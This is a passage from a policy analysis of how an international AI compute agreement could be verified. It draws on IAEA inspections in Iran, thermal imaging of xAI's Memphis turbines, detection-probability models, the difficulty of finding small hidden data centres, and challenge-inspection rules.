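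Iran agreed to a visit in October, but it didn't take place until 21 February 2003, more than six months after the press conference. That is long enough to complete two ninety-day AI training runs in a row. During the visit Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. According to Arms Control Today, the work was further along than the agency had realised. The plants were not necessarily a violation, because Iran was still under the old 180-day rule on design information.

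Inspectors then took environmental samples, mostly by wiping surfaces. In June they told Iran that samples from the pilot plant contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran had said it had never enriched uranium and that no nuclear material had entered the plant. According to the IAEA's August report of the same title, it now blamed the particles on contamination from imported centrifuge parts.

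The front company from the press conference, which the IAEA calls the Kalaye Electric Company, also turned out to matter. Iran admitted that the company's workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied testing any there with uranium, and at first refused to let inspectors take samples. When it allowed them to in August 2003, they noticed that the building had been considerably altered since March. The samples still contained enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's November report, Iran admitted in October that it had tested centrifuges there with 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas, which it had earlier said was lost through leaking valves. Inspectors were also able to interview the man who had run the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001.

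The samples were less decisive about where the particles came from. Although Iran had lied about the tests, the IAEA concluded in 2005 that its results tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium had arrived on imported parts.

Inspectors followed up other public claims with less success. In August 2003 they found no enrichment work at a laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad, and in October they saw none at three locations at an industrial complex in Tehran. Iran later admitted that it had enriched uranium with lasers at Lashkar Ab'ad until January 2003 and had dismantled the equipment in May, the month the IAEA first asked about the site. Finding nothing after months of delay is therefore weak evidence that the original report was false.

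### Thermal images over Memphis

In 2025 a campaign group used a thermal camera to test a claim about an AI data centre. Elon Musk's xAI had installed gas turbines to power its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. In January, according to Gas Outlook, it applied for air permits for 15 turbines it described as permanent. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines, arranged a flight over the site and counted 35 turbines. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates the pictures to 9 April.

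The city's mayor, Paul Young, replied that xAI had told him only 15 were running. SELC flew over again with a thermal camera, and its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off a lot of heat. The first photograph couldn't show which turbines were running, so it didn't contradict the mayor, but he had given a specific number that a second flight could test.

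The images don't show who was responsible for the wrong number. xAI's account reached the public second-hand, through a mayor who may have misunderstood it. The permit application was also for fifteen turbines, so somebody may have confused the turbines xAI planned to keep with the ones it was running. A thermal image also captures only one moment, and it can't show how hard each turbine was running or how many had been running when xAI spoke to the mayor.

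Good evidence did not guarantee enforcement in this case. In May the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would remove some of the turbines, according to SELC (2025), and in July the county gave the company a permit for 15. A lawyer for SELC said in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that the group had hoped the health department would step in after seeing the images, but "that never happened".

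A treaty verifier could use the same method to check a declaration of computing capacity. If each turbine supplied 10 megawatts (an illustrative figure), eighteen more turbines than declared would supply 180 megawatts, enough for about 180,000 H100-equivalents at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts per 10,000. The turbines might be running at part load, so the discrepancy would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove that the state had undeclared chips. The method also fails if the state hides its turbines or if the data centre draws its electricity from the public grid.

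### How much two methods catch together

Suppose technical monitoring catches 70% of violations and human sources catch 50%. A violation escapes only if both miss it, so

combined detection = 1 − chance that both miss

If the two are independent, both miss with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and together they catch 85%. But the same two success rates are compatible with very different totals:

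| How the failures overlap | Both miss | Combined detection |
|---|---|---|
| People catch only violations that monitoring also catches | 30% | 70% |
| The failures are independent | 15% | 85% |
| People catch everything that monitoring misses | 0% | 100% |

An isolated site with carefully vetted staff pushes the total towards 70%. It has no sensors because nobody has declared it, and its staff are loyal, watched or far from anyone they could tell. A government can have a similar effect at declared sites by expelling the inspectors, which ends interviews and may also stop them from servicing their cameras.

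Average detection rates can hide this overlap. Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful. Monitoring catches 95% of the careless and 45% of the careful, while human sources catch 90% of the careless and 10% of the careful. The averages are still 70% and 50%, which would give a combined rate of 85% if the two methods were independent overall. But even if they are independent only within each group, together they catch 99.5% of careless violators and 50.5% of careful ones, for an average of 75%. A state that can choose to be careful has a 50.5% chance of being caught, so a verifier that reports 85% would overstate its chances against the violators it most needs to catch.

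Baker and colleagues make a good argument that technical monitoring also relies on human sources, who are more likely to catch violations that get past the instruments. A state may need hardware researchers and chip-factory staff to defeat chip-based monitoring, and each of them is another potential witness.

The size of this effect depends on how many accomplices the deception needs. In the earlier model of a silent workforce, 55 informed people with a 1% chance each of reporting expose a violation 42% of the time. Adding monitoring that has a 70% chance of detecting the violation raises this to 83%. If the state cuts monitoring's chance to 20% by fooling the sensors, and this takes no extra people, combined detection falls to 54%. If it takes 60 more people who understand what they are doing, combined detection falls only to 75%.

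Physical tampering at many sites probably takes many people, but a software trick may need only two engineers to write it, because the operator can then install it everywhere as a routine update. Verifiers should therefore prefer monitoring devices that a cheater would have to alter one by one, even if a more sophisticated device is harder to defeat in a laboratory.

### When the data centre shrinks

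Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, so an agreement may have to control ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this task into three problems: stopping violations at monitored facilities, keeping new chips from leaving the system, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that finding hidden capacity will become unmanageable first. When the limit falls, inspectors can still check known chips one at a time and track new chips from a handful of factories, but a smaller hidden site is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building.

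Cooling equipment is the clearest example. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures showing that only 3% of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.

The number of places to search also grows as data centres get smaller. One estimate is that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to work through, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for 100 H100-equivalents. Millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt data centre.

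Smaller facilities also provide fewer human sources, since they employ fewer people and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, leave fewer traces. The table gives a rough idea of how quickly human sources decline with facility size. The staff numbers are invented, and each person who understands the violation is again assumed to have a 1% chance a year of reporting it.

| H100-equivalents | People at the site | People who understand the violation | Chance of a report in a year |
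|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 55 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 15 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 6% |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 3% |

On these numbers, a site a thousand times smaller is only about fourteen times less likely to produce a report, because even a project with few chips needs some experts. Each report about a smaller site is also more valuable. A satellite might find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents without a report, but an address from an electrician may be the only way to tell a site with 1,000 from thousands of similar buildings.

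A state can also spread the same amount of compute across many small sites. Training methods that need less communication between chips make this easier, and Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. These sites would be hard to monitor by satellite, but human sources might work better than before. If 100 sites each have one informed manager and 40 researchers work on the project centrally, 140 people understand the violation and the chance of a report rises to 76%. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowers and chip tracking to remain useful when developers split up their training. A project that needs less compute is therefore a greater concern for verifiers than one that spreads its compute out.

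If chip tracking works, the search for hidden sites mostly has to account for chips made before the agreement. Governments could make that search much easier by starting to record who owns and moves AI chips now, while the sites that matter are still large.

### Acting on an ambiguous report

Suppose an electrician tells the verifier that he connected three large transformers at a building that isn't on the register. He never saw any chips, so the building could be a hidden data centre, an aluminium workshop or a cold store.

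The verifier should first protect the electrician by leaving his name out of the file that analysts use and working out how many other people could have given the same information. If his report is wrong, these steps will have taken only a little time and money, less than the steps that follow.

| Step | Cost if the report is false | Danger if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the state for clarification | A few days of officials' time | The state learns of the suspicion and moves the chips |
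| Sample records, staff or chips more heavily | Inspectors' time and disrupted work | The state guesses who talked |
| Demand a challenge inspection | Exposed secrets, a diplomatic row, less support for the next request | The inspectors arrive too late |
| Pause the suspected cluster | Lost computing time | A hidden cluster keeps running |

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, and cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission where the parties can settle such questions quietly. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972. Asking first makes sense for declared sites, where cameras and logs can preserve evidence while the state prepares its answer. If the verifier suspects a hidden site, however, the question would warn the state, so the verifier should first check satellite images, electricity contracts and suppliers' records.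 It could then ask about a dozen buildings at once, eleven of them chosen at random, to avoid exposing its source.

Heavier sampling means applying the usual checks more intensively to the suspect organisation. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an ambiguous finding by having a facility recount all its material, which the IAEA calls time-consuming and costly. Baker and colleagues see a benefit in the cost because it gives operators a reason to keep accurate records. If doubts remain, the verifier could ask for test results more detailed than pass or fail, or for more people to read the code, starting with the company's relevant employees, who may already be allowed to see it.

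A pause is the most expensive step at a declared site. Switching off 100,000 H100s costs about $4.8 million a day at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. A pause might be reasonable if the verifier suspects a forbidden run is under way, but an anonymous message alone shouldn't be enough to trigger one.

The verifier should decide how far to go based on how much each check has changed the odds. In the earlier corroboration example, a report with independent support had about a 38% chance of being true. Suppose the verifier then asks the state for an explanation. If 80% of guilty states and 20% of innocent ones fail to give a convincing answer, an unconvincing answer raises the chance that the report is true to about 71%. An inspection is clearly reasonable at that point, but nearly three in ten such inspections would be of a site with no violation. A treaty has to make that outcome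 tolerable, because otherwise nobody will ask for inspections.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known right to a challenge inspection. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, at a declared site or not, and the inspected state can't refuse. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The state may protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means.

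No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments that suspected violations have preferred private consultations and, in Syria's case, special investigative teams. A government that requests an inspection has to make a public accusation and may reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, it will be embarrassed and can expect a request in return. The unused right may still deter some violations, because a cheat can't rule out an inspection. But the first request will seem more dramatic the longer the right goes unused.

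An AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice inspections routine. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe required each state to accept a yearly quota of inspections, including some challenge inspections outside declared sites. If every member of an AI agreement had to accept, say, ten short-notice inspections a year, a visit to the electrician's building would not amount to an accusation. Some of the ten should be at sites nobody suspects, to protect sources. The quota would also limit the harm from false reports, although a state that planted enough of them could use up the quota.

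Inspectors would have to give less notice at smaller sites. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 chips weigh more than 1,600 tonnes and would fill about 80 lorries. A state could hardly remove them in 12 hours, and satellite images might show the attempt. A site with 1,000 chips holds about 16 tonnes of servers, which one lorry could take away overnight. For small sites, inspectors would need to arrive within hours, or watch the exits from the moment they gave notice.

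Unlike nuclear material, chips would leave no radioactive traces, so inspectors who arrived after the chips were removed would have to look for things that are harder to move, such as transformers, cooling pipes and a floor built for heavy racks, and compare them with the building's supposed purpose. They should also ask the electricity supplier for its meter readings. If a supposed cold store had used ten megawatts day and night until the week of the inspection, its operator would need to explain why.
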